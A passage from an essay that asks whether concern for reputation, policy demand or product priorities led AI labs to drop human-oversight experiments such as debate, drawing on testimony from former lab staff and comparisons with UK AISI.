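The hiring of well-known economists in 2026 raised the same concern about other companies. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation concerned with AI's effect on workers, told Tiku that she expected the new recruits to push for more data, but that the public would lose out if they couldn't speak freely, because few trusted experts know the technology well. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School said that companies can narrow research without censoring anyone, since many of the researchers around him at MIT had imagined working for Anthropic one day.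 Brad Carson, a former university president, said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry, which he didn't name, would not let them publish. Carson chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, so he has no obvious reason to be hostile to the industry.

The companies say they are informing the public. A Google spokesperson said that society needs more data so that decision-makers can respond to what is happening. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, said that Anthropic publishes data even when the data reflect badly on AI. Chatterji argued that publishing quickly helps governments and businesses act in time.

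Google's July report found that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them, and major news outlets repeated the conclusion in their headlines. On the same day, the Pew Research Center reported that 49% of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Google did not need a journal to publicize a finding that could help its image, so the research that improves a company's image can differ from the research that earns academic prestige.

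All this testimony concerns economics and policy, which is a problem for the reputational explanation. If labs chose what to study out of fear of embarrassment, job losses should be among the first subjects they drop, since every employee and politician understands them. A finding that judges do badly after a debate would hardly make the news. Brundage himself thought that policy research should happen outside companies more often than safety research should. Reputation may well shape which findings about jobs a lab publishes, but it gives a lab little reason to prefer studying jobs to running experiments on judges.

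### What changed inside the labs

Labs became less open, but only after OpenAI's debate work had ended. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure and that there was still room for research with no commercial use. Transformer dates the clampdown on publishing at OpenAI and DeepMind to around 2022, when both companies were turning their research into products. The clampdown could still have discouraged anyone from resuming the debate work.

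A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers, and that most of their comments were about how things looked. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," he said. Researchers who expect a refusal don't start the project, so there is no rejected paper to find. The former employee didn't mention oversight experiments.

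Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, is more critical of the researchers. In *What just happened?*, an essay on how safety researchers helped to speed up AI, he argues that the oversight ideas of 2018, including debate, were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering their inventors went on to do, chiefly RLHF. He thinks many people in the field want to have influence that feels important, and that the most powerful ways to get it tend to come with money, prestige and closeness to power. He includes himself, and admits that he once voted down a forum post because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

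This fits the move of almost the whole debate group to InstructGPT, but "immediately" is too strong, because Irving and Christiano were running debates between people in 2019. Some of the engineering also served the debate plan, which needed models that could argue. Ngo cites a report that in 2019 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. A researcher could sincerely believe in that reason and also enjoy the prestige, and Ngo concedes that it is hard to know why any particular person accepted an argument. He also mostly criticizes machine-learning researchers, so his criticism doesn't explain why social scientists in particular would leave.

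### Looking for a refused experiment

Showing that reputation pushed labs away from oversight experiments would require a case, such as a lab refusing to fund a study of human judges because the result could look bad, shelving a finished one, or passing over a researcher for promotion because such work earned too little credit. None of the people quoted above describes such a case. Their accounts make it plausible but aren't evidence that it happened.

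Some evidence also counts against this explanation. OpenAI's team published the flaw in debate, Google DeepMind published disappointing results with model judges, and Bridgers's team reported how often paid raters misjudged answers from Google's own Gemini models.

Most of these results reflect badly on a research method such as debate, which is unlikely to lose a lab customers. A harder test of a lab's willingness to publish would be a study showing that the raters who trained a current product had rewarded false answers. The Gemini study met this test only in part, because its raters were recruited through Prolific. Outsiders also cannot see any unflattering studies that a lab withheld.

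### Telling reputation from policy demand

Policy demand and concern for reputation usually lead labs to the same study, because answering lawmakers' questions about jobs also makes a lab look helpful. In a notice for its economics team, OpenAI combines both aims in one sentence, writing that the team's work should shape the company's internal strategy and the global conversation.

Unpublished research doesn't help distinguish these two explanations either. A lab may keep a study private because only a product team needed it, or because the communications staff disliked the result. Some testimony about OpenAI supports a third explanation, that products took priority. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left within months, and that employees had nine days to test GPT-4o before launch.

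UK AISI has no products to protect, yet it has run persuasion experiments with tens of thousands of people. Concern for a company's image therefore isn't needed to explain interest in persuasion, which governments may study because they worry about elections. But the institute's researchers still gain from publishing in *Science*, so comparing it with the labs reveals little about individual researchers' motives.

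A lab's record of its publication reviews, with dates, reasons and the direction of each result, would be the most useful document for telling the two explanations apart. If demand for the research decides what gets published, approval should depend on whether anyone needs the answer. If concern for reputation decides, a study that finds time savings should pass more easily than an equally careful one that finds job losses. For oversight, the equivalent would be a manager's reply to a proposal to hire someone to study judges. Rejecting it because no team needs the work would point to demand, while rejecting it because the lab could never publish the results would point to reputation.

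If labs registered their human experiments in advance, as UK AISI did for its 2026 persuasion study, outsiders without access to internal files would at least know which experiments never led to a paper and could ask about them.
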